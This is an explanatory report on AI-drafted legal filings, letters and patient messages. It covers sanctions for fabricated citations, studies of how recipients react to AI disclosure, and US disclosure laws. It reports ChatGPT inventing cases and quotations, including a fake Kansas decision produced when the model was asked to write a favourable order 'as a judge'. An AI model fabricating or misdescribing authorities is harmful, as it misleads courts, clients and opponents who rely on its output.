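The hospital could use software to compare every dose in the letter with the final medication orders before the doctor signs. That check would have caught this error without relying on anyone to notice it. The letter should also say why a dose changed. If it had read "metoprolol reduced from 100 mg to 50 mg because of a slow pulse", anyone who later saw 100 mg on the medication list would have had a reason to question it.

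## Lawyers' letters and court filings

Court filings get a more hostile reading than discharge letters, where a wrong dose can spread because each doctor who reads it has reason to trust it. The opposing lawyer gains by finding mistakes and the judge can punish them, so there is now a detailed public record of AI errors that lawyers signed. There is almost no evidence about the letters lawyers write that no judge reads.

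### What a lawyer certifies by signing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs or files a paper in an American federal court, or later relies on it in argument, certifies two things about it. Its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law, and its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to have it later. The lawyer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

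In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Kansas explained how the rule applies to AI errors. The test is objective, so a lawyer who honestly believed an invented case was real has still broken the rule if a reasonable lawyer would have looked it up. The duty is also nondelegable, meaning the signer can't hand it to a colleague. Any sanction must go no further than needed to deter a repeat.

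Courts disagree about whether a judge can sanction a lawyer for an honest mistake when the other side hasn't requested it. The federal appeals court that covers New York requires the judge to find bad faith if the lawyer had no chance to correct the filing, but the Kansas court doesn't.

### The duties that also cover letters

Rule 11 applies only to papers presented to a court. Letters fall under the rules of professional conduct, which most states base on model rules from the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies those model rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but courts cite it.

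Under the opinion, competence requires lawyers to understand what a tool can and can't do, and to check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to reread every contract. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that staff are trained and follow their professional duties.

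Lawyers also need a client's informed consent before they put case information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a US Justice Department lawyer who uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform. Two of the documents were under a court's protective order, and others contained employees' personal details, some of them medical.

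The ABA's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of material fact or law to opponents and other outsiders. A lawyer who files an invented case without checking it breaks Rule 11. Citing the same case in a letter to an insurer probably doesn't break Rule 4.1 if the lawyer believes the case is real, though it may still be incompetent work.

In June 2025, the English High Court held in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it in court or to advise a client, even if somebody else did the research. The court was considering two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that don't exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research that his own client did with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities were invented. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and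 told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, because guidance alone had not worked.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In another incident, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian, quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the precedent came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Because such answers appear in search results, a lawyer can now rely on AI without having decided to use it.

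### Five signatures and no check

*Lexos* is a patent dispute about changing the image of a cursor on a website. The retailer Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had left out part of the agreed definition of "cursor image". Lexos's lawyers replied with a brief in July 2025. The court later identified 11 sets of false or misleading citations in it, some of which the lawyers had repeated in a second brief.

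The lawyer who wrote the disputed passages had asked ChatGPT to take "the role of a judge" and write an order in his client's favor, with supporting cases. ChatGPT produced very favorable cases, including an invented Kansas decision with a real case number. That number belonged to a Social Security appeal that the judge reading the brief had handled.

Five lawyers had signed:

| Signatory | What the lawyer did | Sanction besides a public reprimand |
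|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Used ChatGPT twice and checked nothing | $5,000, removal from the case, and an order to report himself to state regulators |
| Lead lawyer | Did not read the briefs | $3,000 and an order to adopt checking procedures |
| Senior colleague | Did not read the briefs and was abroad when they went in | $3,000 |
| Local lawyer | Read both on the day they were due but looked up no citations | $1,000 |
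| Junior lawyer | Drafted other passages and made small edits to the drafter's work | None |

The court accepted that only the drafter knew about the AI, but found that all five had broken Rule 11 because none had confirmed that the cases existed and supported the argument. The junior lawyer escaped a fine because his superiors had put him in what the court called an "untenable position", with no instructions to question a lawyer with 30 years' experience.

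The lead lawyer's firm had banned AI for court documents, and its lawyers argued that they had no reason to suspect a drafter from another firm. The court replied that a ban without training, enforcement or checking would not prevent a repeat. It was equally unimpressed by the drafter's promise never to use AI for case law again, because he had broken the rule by using a tool he didn't understand and failing to check the results.

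The local lawyer had noticed an incomplete citation in an earlier brief, looked up the case and corrected it. This time the false citations looked complete, so nothing prompted him to look up the cases. Clinicians similarly tend to fix the visible faults in a portal draft. The court did not count reading the brief as checking its authorities.

Read literally, the ruling would require all five lawyers to look up the same citations. The court pointed out that those who had not worked on the briefs could have left their names off. A firm could also have one lawyer check the citations and give the others the evidence. Langham (2026) describes a firm that, after its own AI errors, began requiring a PDF of the source opinion for every quotation. Another signatory could then confirm the work quickly, but it is unclear whether a judge would accept this as each lawyer's own inquiry.

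The errors also hurt the client. Once the court had struck out the bad material, only three of the brief's case citations were left.

### Drafts that arrive at the last minute

Federal courts often require lawyers from other states to work with a local one, who may receive the finished brief hours before the deadline. In November 2026, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

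The Kansas lawyer also received the drafts on the due date. He had admitted his fault and given up work as local counsel for 12 months, but he still had to pay $1,000. The two judges differed on how much a late draft should reduce the penalty, but both found a breach. A lawyer who has no time to check a brief can ask for more time or refuse to sign.

*Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc.* is another case with false AI citations. In it, Judge Kearney (2026) explains that local lawyers in Pennsylvania swear to ensure that their out-of-town colleagues follow the court's rules. One lawyer had to pay $4,000 to a legal services organization. eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026) reports that the judge faulted her for not correcting the errors herself and for firing a subordinate rather than accepting responsibility for supervision.

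### Removing the quotation marks

In January 2026, a lawyer in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a state court that handles corporate disputes, filed a brief with fictitious citations and invented quotations. The other side pointed them out five days later. The next day he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks from the invented statements but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, describes a corrected brief that still cited a 2002 decision for the principle that fiduciaries (people who manage something on others' behalf) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organizations they serve. The decision is real, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such principle.

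When the other side objected again, the lawyer wrote to the court that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. He also complained that his opponents hadn't discussed the errors with him first. Will replied that there was nothing to negotiate about false citations, and that a lawyer can't satisfy Rule 11 by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program."

According to Brinsa, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was running a pilot of the tool, which he used to help draft and condense the arguments. He left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not recheck them before filing. In November, Will ordered him to pay $2,500 but spared the firm, which had a policy requiring experienced lawyers to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

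Even when a lawyer asks an AI only to condense a paragraph, not to find new cases, the edit can change how the paragraph describes a court's decision. A citation check done before the last AI edit is therefore out of date.

### Which checks would have caught the errors

The Kansas court described each of the 11 problems in the *Lexos* brief in enough detail for a reader to work out the simplest check that would have exposed it.

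| Simplest check that would have worked | Problems exposed |
|---|---|
| Look up the citation | 2 |
| Search the cited opinion for the quoted words | 7 |
| Read the opinion to see what it decided | 2 |

Only one problem involved a case that didn't exist, and another involved a real case with the wrong citation. Software can do the first two checks in seconds, and here they would have flagged nine of the 11.

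They would not have shown how to fix the brief. Lexos had quoted one appeals decision, *Liquid Dynamics*, as saying that courts should not exclude an expert merely for using an incorrect definition of a patent's terms. A search would have revealed that the quotation was invented. But the court in that case had approved excluding expert evidence based on an incorrect definition, so a lawyer who deleted the quotation and kept the citation would still have cited the case to the judge for the opposite of what it decided.

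New rules may encourage lawyers to do only the easy checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes a change to one set of court rules that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A narrow reading of this requirement would allow lawyers to cite a case correctly even if it doesn't support their argument. Rule 11 is broader because it covers the legal claim itself.

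Lawyers still need to read the authorities that specialist research tools cite. Many of these tools retrieve legal documents and then write an answer from them, which should reduce invention. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Those rates are for answers to test questions, before any lawyer had reviewed them, and newer versions may do better. But in *Milton Robinson Teletor Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Connecticut sanctioned a lawyer who had cited invented authorities from a specialist tool called Descrybe.AI.

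### Why 2,184 cases give no error rate

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions involving AI fabrications. The number of cases in it more than quadrupled in 11 months. It contained 509 in November 2025, according to a newspaper article that the Kansas court cited, and 1,600 in June 2026, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). On October 10, 2026, it contained 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026).

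This can't tell us how often AI-assisted filings contain fabrications. The number of known cases depends on three things:

known cases = F × r × d

The number of fabrication cases on record depends on how many filings are AI-assisted, what share of them contain a fabrication, and what share of those fabrications a court notices and writes about. Suppose lawyers and litigants made a million AI-assisted filings and courts identified 1,000 with fabrications. If courts caught every one, 0.1% of the filings would contain a fabrication. If they caught one in 20, 2% would.

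Nobody knows F or d. Stanford researchers examined 127,518 complaints from four county courts in California and Oklahoma for signs of AI-written text, but proving AI use "is another matter", according to the university's headline on the work, listed by Brinsa. The detection rate, d, has probably risen, since lawyers now know what to look for and may get paid for finding it. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, describes courts awarding fees to lawyers who exposed their opponents' bad citations. An attorney in one New York case was ordered to pay nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

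It is also unclear which cases belong on such a list. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally requires a court to have found or implied that someone relied on fabricated material, but it includes some decisions where AI use was alleged and never confirmed. Nebraska's supreme court recently dealt with a brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer denied using AI to write that part, and the court didn't determine where the cases came from. A different tracker still counted it as an AI incident, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026). The Nebraska court said lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

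Many of the cases don't involve a professional's signature. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classifies 64% of 100 British entries as people or companies representing themselves and only 18% as lawyers or their firms. Lee warns against treating those shares as a comparison of error rates. People without lawyers may make more mistakes, or they may be more common in the employment and immigration tribunals that supply many of the entries.

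### Letters that no judge reads

No published study appears to have measured how often lawyers use AI to draft letters to clients, opponents or insurers, how much they edit those drafts, or how many errors remain in the letters they send. Letters of advice are confidential and settlement letters usually stay between the parties, so we would expect to hear of few fabrications even if they were common.

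Most of the known examples came to light through something public, such as a court case. In the Haringey case, the council's lawyers asked for copies of the cited cases they couldn't find. The law centre on the other side replied that any citation errors were easily explained, and didn't supply the cases. That letter became known only because the dispute was already in court.

The nearest well-documented example of bad advice comes from consultants. In 2025, Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report on the welfare system that included an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic noticed the report's errors after the government published it. If Deloitte had sent the same text as a private letter, the client would have had to find them itself.

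Recipients differ in how well they can protect themselves. An insurer has staff who can look up a case, though it may just ignore a weak demand and tell nobody. A tenant who gets a demand letter citing an invented precedent may pay. The *Cojom* case gives some idea of this imbalance, although it involved a brief that a judge read, not a letter. Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* reports that the court had awarded more than $214,000 against a pizzeria whose owner was representing himself, and that the judge found the AI misuse more troubling for that reason.

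Clients hire lawyers because they don't know the law, so they are poorly placed to check the advice they receive and may not discover a mistake until they act on it. They can then sue for negligence, which gives the lawyer a reason to be careful, but an opponent who believed a false letter usually can't sue the lawyer for negligence.

Evidence from medicine suggests that lawyers, too, will miss errors and omissions in fluent drafts, but it is only a rough guide because a lawyer may spend an hour on an important letter, while a doctor spends a minute or two on a reply. Law firms could measure how often their own lawyers miss such problems. Many keep both the draft and the sent version, and a second lawyer could check a sample of sent letters against the case files and the law. If that lawyer found no serious error in 300 randomly chosen letters, the true rate of letters with serious errors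 would probably be below 1%. The firm could publish the count without revealing any client's business.

Such a study would need to check more than citations, because many letters cite no law. Their most important content is often what the client wants, which can't be looked up in a database. Bot Mutiny describes an extreme case in which an English police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible, to get the highest sentence. Every fact in such a statement could match the transcript even if the feelings were not hers, and only she could have confirmed the feelings.

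An AI-drafted settlement letter can contain an error that is easy to miss. Suppose a client tells her lawyer that she will accept $40,000 if the insurer pays within 30 days, and otherwise wants a trial. The AI draft offers to settle for $40,000 but leaves out the deadline. The amount is right, there is no citation to look up, and the letter reads well, so the lawyer has to remember the conversation or go back to the notes to catch the omission.

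## How recipients judge these messages, and whether they should be told

Recipients' opinions are poor evidence that a message is correct. A client could think a settlement letter excellent because its tone is courteous and the amount is right, even though her lawyer left out her 30-day deadline. Their opinions still matter because a patient or client who distrusts a message may ignore good advice in it.

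Surveys often don't distinguish between how good the text seems, whether readers can tell who wrote it, and how they feel once they know. In the main studies of patient-portal replies, patients and laypeople rated AI-written replies higher than clinicians' own, and readers were poor at identifying which were AI-written. Patients rated the same text slightly lower when it was labeled as written by AI.

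### Patients' ratings of the text and of the label

The largest study of patients is *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed the volunteer patient advisory committee of Duke University Health System in North Carolina in late 2023, and 1,455 of the 2,511 members responded. Over three weeks, the survey presented three invented exchanges with a doctor, about a routine refill, a drug's side effect and a scan that might show cancer.

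Physicians wrote half of the replies as they normally would. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote the other half, which physicians checked and changed minimally. Each reply was labeled as human-written, labeled as AI-written, or left unlabeled. Some labels were deliberately false so that the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text.

| Comparison | Difference in satisfaction, on a 5-point scale | 95% confidence interval |
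|---|---|---|
| AI's text over physicians' text | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Human label over AI label | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.22 |
| No label over AI label | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.17 |

Respondents also found the AI's replies more useful than the physicians' (by 0.28 points) and felt more cared for when they read them (by 0.43). Most were satisfied with either kind of reply (85% for the AI's and 76% for the physicians').

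The label had a small effect. A difference of 0.13 would arise if 13 people in every 100 lowered their score by one point and the rest ignored the label. The share of satisfied respondents was 78% with an AI label, 81% with no label and 82% with a human one.

Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had written the text. If it didn't, an honestly labeled AI reply would still score about 0.17 points above an honestly labeled physician's reply (0.30 minus 0.13). These results give little support to a clinic's fear that disclosure will cancel out the benefit of better-written replies. But the label didn't help readers tell better replies from worse ones, since it lowered the scores of physician-written and AI-written replies by about the same amount.

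The label also had much the same effect whether the message was about a refill request or a possible cancer. The researchers suggest that patients haven't yet formed views about which uses of AI are acceptable. It probably also matters that nobody in the study was waiting to hear whether they had cancer.

In a follow-up survey, 893 of the respondents ranked five sentences disclosing AI's role. A third ranked this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." That support is modest, since random choices would have given each sentence a fifth of the first places. The sentence was the shortest of the five, and Duke's researchers say their health system is adopting it.

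The sentence is also vague, because "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker. If the doctor sends the draft unedited, "written by Dr. T." is untrue. The team had worded all five sentences to make patients comfortable, and how comfortable a sentence makes them may be a poor measure of how well it informs them.

Cavalier and colleagues inferred the preferences of Duke's respondents from satisfaction scores, which were slightly higher without disclosure. They didn't ask respondents what they preferred. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* nevertheless reports that the respondents valued transparency over nondisclosure, which may well be true.

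A smaller study found a much bigger preference for the AI's text. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 30 research volunteers to rate replies to 59 messages from Stanford's records. Average satisfaction was 3.96 out of 5 for the AI's replies and 3.05 for the clinicians'.

Part of the reason is that the comparison was harder on the clinicians. The team had picked the AI system whose replies other clinicians rated highest, while the clinicians' replies were the ones they had actually sent. Those averaged 254 characters, or about 45 words, against 1,471 characters for the AI's. Volunteers preferred longer replies from clinicians but not from the AI, which suggests that the shortest replies annoyed them. But a doctor who writes "Yes, same dose, see you Thursday" to a patient of ten years may have sent what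 that patient needed, even if a survey volunteer who doesn't know either of them sees only a curt reply.

The volunteers were most satisfied with the AI's answers about heart problems, while clinicians gave the highest quality ratings to its answers about hormones and diabetes.

### Whether readers can tell who wrote it

*Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* (Kaur, Budko and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 49 primary care clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania saw 20 replies to patients, half from doctors and half from GPT-3.5. The clinicians correctly identified 73% of the AI's replies and 50% of the doctors'.

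The clinicians correctly identified 73% of the AI replies, but they also took half of the doctors' replies for AI, so they were right about 62% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing. Their suspicions would be even less reliable in a clinic that uses AI for a minority of its messages. If 20 of every 100 replies started from an AI draft, readers this accurate would suspect about 15 of those 20, but also 40 of the other 80, so nearly three quarters of their suspicions would be wrong.

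Clinicians don't seem to be better than the public at telling AI replies from human ones. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a survey by Nov and colleagues in which 392 American laypeople classified both kinds of reply correctly about 65% of the time. In a urology study by Robinson and colleagues, five volunteers were right 59% of the time. The review gives a range from 24% among patients to 73% among clinicians, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 73% covers only the AI's replies, and the 24% comes from five patient advisers who could not distinguish the author of 76% of the messages they saw. The 24% probably isn't the same measure, because guessing would do better.

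Readers are no better at telling whether AI wrote a health coach's message. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, a study of weight-loss messages, participants mistook half of the AI messages for human ones and correctly identified 62.5% of the human-written ones.

These portal studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and newer models are presumably harder to spot. The tests also compared purely AI text with purely human text, but patients usually receive something in between, such as an AI draft with two sentences cut and a date corrected. It isn't obvious whether such a message should count as AI or human writing. Recipients who want to know whether AI helped will therefore have to rely on the sender to tell them.

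### What disclosure costs outside medicine

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Their article *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) explains that people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI. A positive view of technology reduced the loss only slightly. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), their academic paper on the experiments, reports that the loss persisted when they reworded the admission, when they made it voluntary or compulsory, and when people already knew about the AI.

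Concealing AI use was risky because trust could fall most when somebody else revealed it. A single message is unlikely to show that AI drafted it, but a hospital that sends thousands of AI-drafted replies a month should expect some patients to find out, perhaps because a doctor overlooked a placeholder such as "[insert date]".

Other research suggests that the type of disclosure does matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news writing, found that not every disclosure of AI use reduced trust. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because readers may judge a news article differently from a colleague's work.

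Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), propose that the penalty arises because people first find the use of AI unusual, then doubt the commitment and sincerity of the person using it, and so trust that person less. They asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance who screens job applicants with ChatGPT, and 76 had concerns. Some of the 76 thought she was "taking the easy route".

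Those interviews are weak support for the theory because the questions were leading. In one question, the researchers defined a kind of legitimacy as being "seen as common practice", and they then counted how often people mentioned what was common. But a separate experiment found the same sequence, in which AI use seems unusual, then uncommitted and insincere, and trust falls. If the penalty does begin with people finding AI use unusual, it should shrink as drafting assistants become common, though the researchers say it is unclear whether it will. Their imagined manager had also let ChatGPT help choose people, whereas a doctor who corrects a draft still makes the decision.

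The penalty can be far larger than it was at Duke. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere, caring* (Dolan, 2025) describes Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman's survey of 1,158 American professionals, each of whom read one of eight versions of an email congratulating a team. The email came from either the participant or their supervisor, and AI's role ranged from light editing to writing most of the message from a short prompt. When AI had only edited the supervisor's email, 93% accepted the supervisor as its author, compared with 25% when AI had written most of it and participants didn't see the prompt.

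CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reports that 83% of participants thought the supervisor sincere when AI use was light, compared with 40% to 52% when it was heavy. Yet they rated the heavily assisted emails as no less effective, and most said they were comfortable with a supervisor using AI this way.

Congratulations are an extreme case because they convey almost nothing except that the boss noticed and took the trouble to write, so little is left if the boss took no trouble. A patient who asks whether to stop lisinopril mainly wants the right answer. This difference in what recipients want probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, although they also measured different things (satisfaction with a message at Duke, the sender's sincerity here). According to USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*,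 other research by Cardon found that workers tolerate AI in routine messages but judge it more harshly in sympathy notes and performance reviews. A doctor's letter to a widow is more like a sympathy note than a routine message about a refill.

Participants also judged their own use of AI less harshly than their managers'. Cardon suggests that people assume they would read their own AI-assisted email carefully and make it sound like themselves, but imagine that the manager didn't take the time. If he is right, people object more to the sender's apparent inattention than to AI's wording.

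The penalty can also fall on people who don't use AI. *Generative AI as Third Agent* describes research on suggested replies in which participants found a partner less cooperative when they merely thought the partner was using AI. The Pennsylvania clinicians mistook half of the human-written replies for AI-written ones, but they knew that AI had written some of the replies. A doctor who types every word may lose some trust as patients grow suspicious, and staying silent about AI doesn't protect that doctor.

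### Judging somebody else's mail

Few of the people in these studies had any stake in the message they judged.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues | 1,455 members of a patient panel | Replies to invented questions |
| Kim and colleagues | 30 research volunteers | Replies to other patients' real questions |
| Kaur and colleagues | 49 clinicians | Replies to other clinicians' patients |
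| Cardon and Coman | 1,158 professionals | An imagined email about a team's success |
| Schilke and Reimann (2026) | 130 people recruited online | An imagined acquaintance's use of ChatGPT |

Real recipients could react more or less strongly. A woman who has seen the same doctor for 15 years may be hurt to learn that software wrote the kind sentence about her husband, or she may be so relieved to have an answer that she doesn't care. Someone who pays a lawyer by the hour also has a financial reason to mind, which none of the studies in the table tested.

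A clinic could test the effect of disclosure by adding a line about AI to a random half of its reviewed replies. It could then compare how often patients in each group write back, call the office or follow the advice, which would be more interesting than comparing satisfaction scores.

### The argument for telling recipients

The case for disclosure has four steps:

1. People who see a professional's name on a message assume that the professional gave it personal attention.
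2. They care whether this is true.
3. Sometimes it is false.
4. So a message that doesn't mention AI misleads some of the people who receive it.

Indirect evidence suggests that readers assume a human is involved unless they learn otherwise. At Duke, replies with no label scored about the same as replies with a human label. Anand Chowdhury, one of the researchers, told Healio that patients might be making this assumption, and that this could change as they get used to AI (*‘Reassuring’ findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages*, 2025).

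One objection is that delegated letters have long been familiar, and a patient who has dealt with a busy clinic may assume only that somebody competent handled the question. The Duke result fits that reading just as well, because "a human wrote this" is a much weaker belief than "my doctor wrote this". The first step of the argument should therefore claim only that readers assume a person has dealt with their message. The argument still works, because a draft that the doctor sends unread doesn't meet even that expectation.

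The evidence is mixed on whether readers care that AI was involved. Focus group participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted clinics to distinguish AI-generated messages clearly from clinicians' notes. One said, "I want to know upfront if this is summarizing or interpreting my results." But in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, a study of heart care, an AI developer pointed out that doctors don't tell patients when they have looked something up in a book or on the internet. Some patients in that study took a similar view. One wasn't worried about how the clinic reached a result as long as someone said whether it was good or bad.

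Comparing the AI to a book makes sense when the doctor reads what it says, thinks about the patient and then answers, but not when the AI has written the whole answer, addressed to the patient by name, and the doctor only has to press send.

The penalty for disclosure is evidence that people care, since scores fell when only the label changed. Opponents of disclosure could fairly call part of this penalty a prejudice against good messages, because the label at Duke also lowered the scores of replies that physicians wrote themselves. But recipients can also use the information to decide what to do with a message. A patient who knows that software drafted the reply might compare the dose with the one on the bottle, or might dismiss sound advice. The Duke survey can't show which happens more often, because nobody in it had a decision to make.

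The third step, that the assumption is sometimes false, is easy to support. In the MedStar simulation, physicians missed two thirds of the planted errors, and two of the five lawyers who signed the *Lexos* briefs hadn't read them. But the second example could have happened before AI, because the two lawyers had relied on a colleague.

Still, a colleague who drafts a reply has at least thought about the question, while if the doctor sends an AI draft unread, there may be nobody who has. The long history of delegation is therefore a good defense of AI drafts only if somebody reviews them properly.

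A label can also mislead patients. If a doctor largely rewrote a reply, labeling it "Generated by AI" understates the doctor's part, and the patient may wrongly conclude that no one looked at it. Cavalier and colleagues cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who argues that a bare notice means little to patients, while a full explanation of the technology may overwhelm them. Voluntary disclosure also puts honest clinics at a disadvantage, because a clinic that labels its messages loses a little trust, while one that doesn't loses none until someone finds out. A rule that applied to both would at least remove that advantage.

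Cavalier and colleagues favor disclosure. They argue that patients have a right to know where the information about their care comes from, and that hiding AI's role would give doctors more power in a relationship where they already hold most of it. They also think that letting each patient choose whether to be told about AI would be ethically reasonable but difficult to run.

The argument is convincing for messages that nobody has really checked. It is weaker for a draft that the doctor has read, compared with the chart and corrected, because the patient then gets most of what she would expect from a message the doctor signed. If the doctor has done this, a more useful label than Duke's would mention both the AI's part and the doctor's: "AI helped to draft this reply. Dr. Lee read your message and checked the answer."

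### California's AB 3030

California has a similar rule. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and to explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, throughout an online chat or video, and at the start and end of an audio message. Messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters don't need one.

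None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The Medical Board of California (2024) lists this exemption among the amendments legislators made as the bill moved through the legislature.

Most replies in this field should fall under the exemption, because a clinician normally approves each draft. If the woman with the cough lived in California and her doctor read the reply before sending it, the clinic wouldn't have to tell her about the AI. The reviewer doesn't have to be the signatory. The exemption would also apply if a licensed nurse checked a reply that goes out under the doctor's name, but not if the only reviewer were a medical assistant without a license.

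The law doesn't define "read and reviewed", and it doesn't require the reviewer to open the chart, look at the patient's original question or keep a record of the review.

### Newer rules

California has since passed two related laws, but neither changes the exemption. The California Legislature's *AB-489 Health care professions* (2025) is about deceptive professional titles, not drafts that a real doctor signs. The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), who wrote the bill, described it as a way to act against chatbots that pass themselves off as nurses, doctors or psychologists.

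The other law, AB 1979, is closer to the problem of careless review. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and it will probably take effect in January 2027. According to the final text on GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), health facilities must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI output informs a patient's care. They also may not let AI independently perform a clinical function that requires a license. (GovBuddy's summary credits the new law with the disclaimer too, but that comes from AB 3030.)

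Earlier versions of the bill required more. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), legislators dropped a requirement that no clinical decision rest solely on an AI system's output. They also stopped requiring professionals to exercise their own judgment, and instead required only that they keep the ability to do so. A doctor with 40 minutes to answer 80 messages nominally still has that ability, but has little time to use it. Bonta had warned that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The bill's opponents, including Epic, argued that it was too rigid.

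The ban on independent clinical work by AI may matter more than the clause about judgment. AB 3030 seems to presuppose that a clinic may send unreviewed clinical messages if it labels them. If such a message tells a patient to change a dose, AI has arguably performed a licensed function by itself, and a label wouldn't make that lawful under AB 1979. A reply that the doctor approved without reading might also count as independent work by AI, but a court would have to decide that.

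Texas Senate Bill 1188 allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record, but they must review the records the AI creates and disclose that they used it. If a drafting assistant read the woman's chart and suggested replacing lisinopril, her doctor would probably have to tell her that AI was used in Texas but not in California.

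A second Texas law, House Bill 149, has required plain-language notice since January 2026 when providers use AI in treatment, according to Phelps Dunbar's *AI in Health Care* (2026). The notice is due by the date of treatment, except in emergencies. The law firm suggests that providers may need to update intake papers, consent forms and portal notices. A patient could therefore sign a form in January and receive an AI-drafted reply in June with nothing in the reply linking it to that form. This spares good messages the disclosure penalty, but the patient learns very little about any one of them. It is also debatable whether a reply that a doctor has signed counts as using AI in treatment.

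Other states have narrower laws. Louisiana's, in force since August 2026, requires professionals to tell patients before recording a visit for AI to transcribe, but doesn't cover drafted messages. The American Medical Association lists Utah, Illinois and Nevada among the states with laws on AI in mental health care.

### When the review is only a click

Suppose a California clinic sends 1,000 AI-drafted replies, none labeled as such. Its clinicians read 900 of them properly and approve the other 100 without a proper read. The first 900 patients have lost little, because a professional checked their answers. The other 100 get neither the check nor the warning, so they are worse off than patients of a clinic that openly sends unreviewed messages, who at least know to be careful and have been told how to reach a person.

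Strictly, those 100 replies break the law because nobody read and reviewed them, but that would be hard to prove. A regulator could ask for the software's logs, but they would expose only the most obvious cases. A doctor who sent a 169-word draft four seconds after opening it didn't read it, but one who had it open for two minutes may have read it twice or been on the phone.

Clinics can avoid the disclaimer by having a licensed person review every message. This exemption usefully encourages review, but a quick look qualifies just as a careful one does, and takes much less time. The law firm Sheppard Mullin mentioned concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advised health care companies to strengthen their procedures so that review doesn't become a "rubber stamp".

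A licensed professional who reviews a draft carelessly is still answerable if the advice does harm. This accountability has some value to the patient afterward, but it doesn't correct a wrong dose before she takes it.

Legislators could make the exemption depend on evidence that review works. A clinic might have to test its clinicians with planted errors and show that they catch most of the serious ones. Judging by the MedStar results, many clinics would fail and have to label their messages until they improved. The rule would be demanding, and small practices would struggle with the testing.

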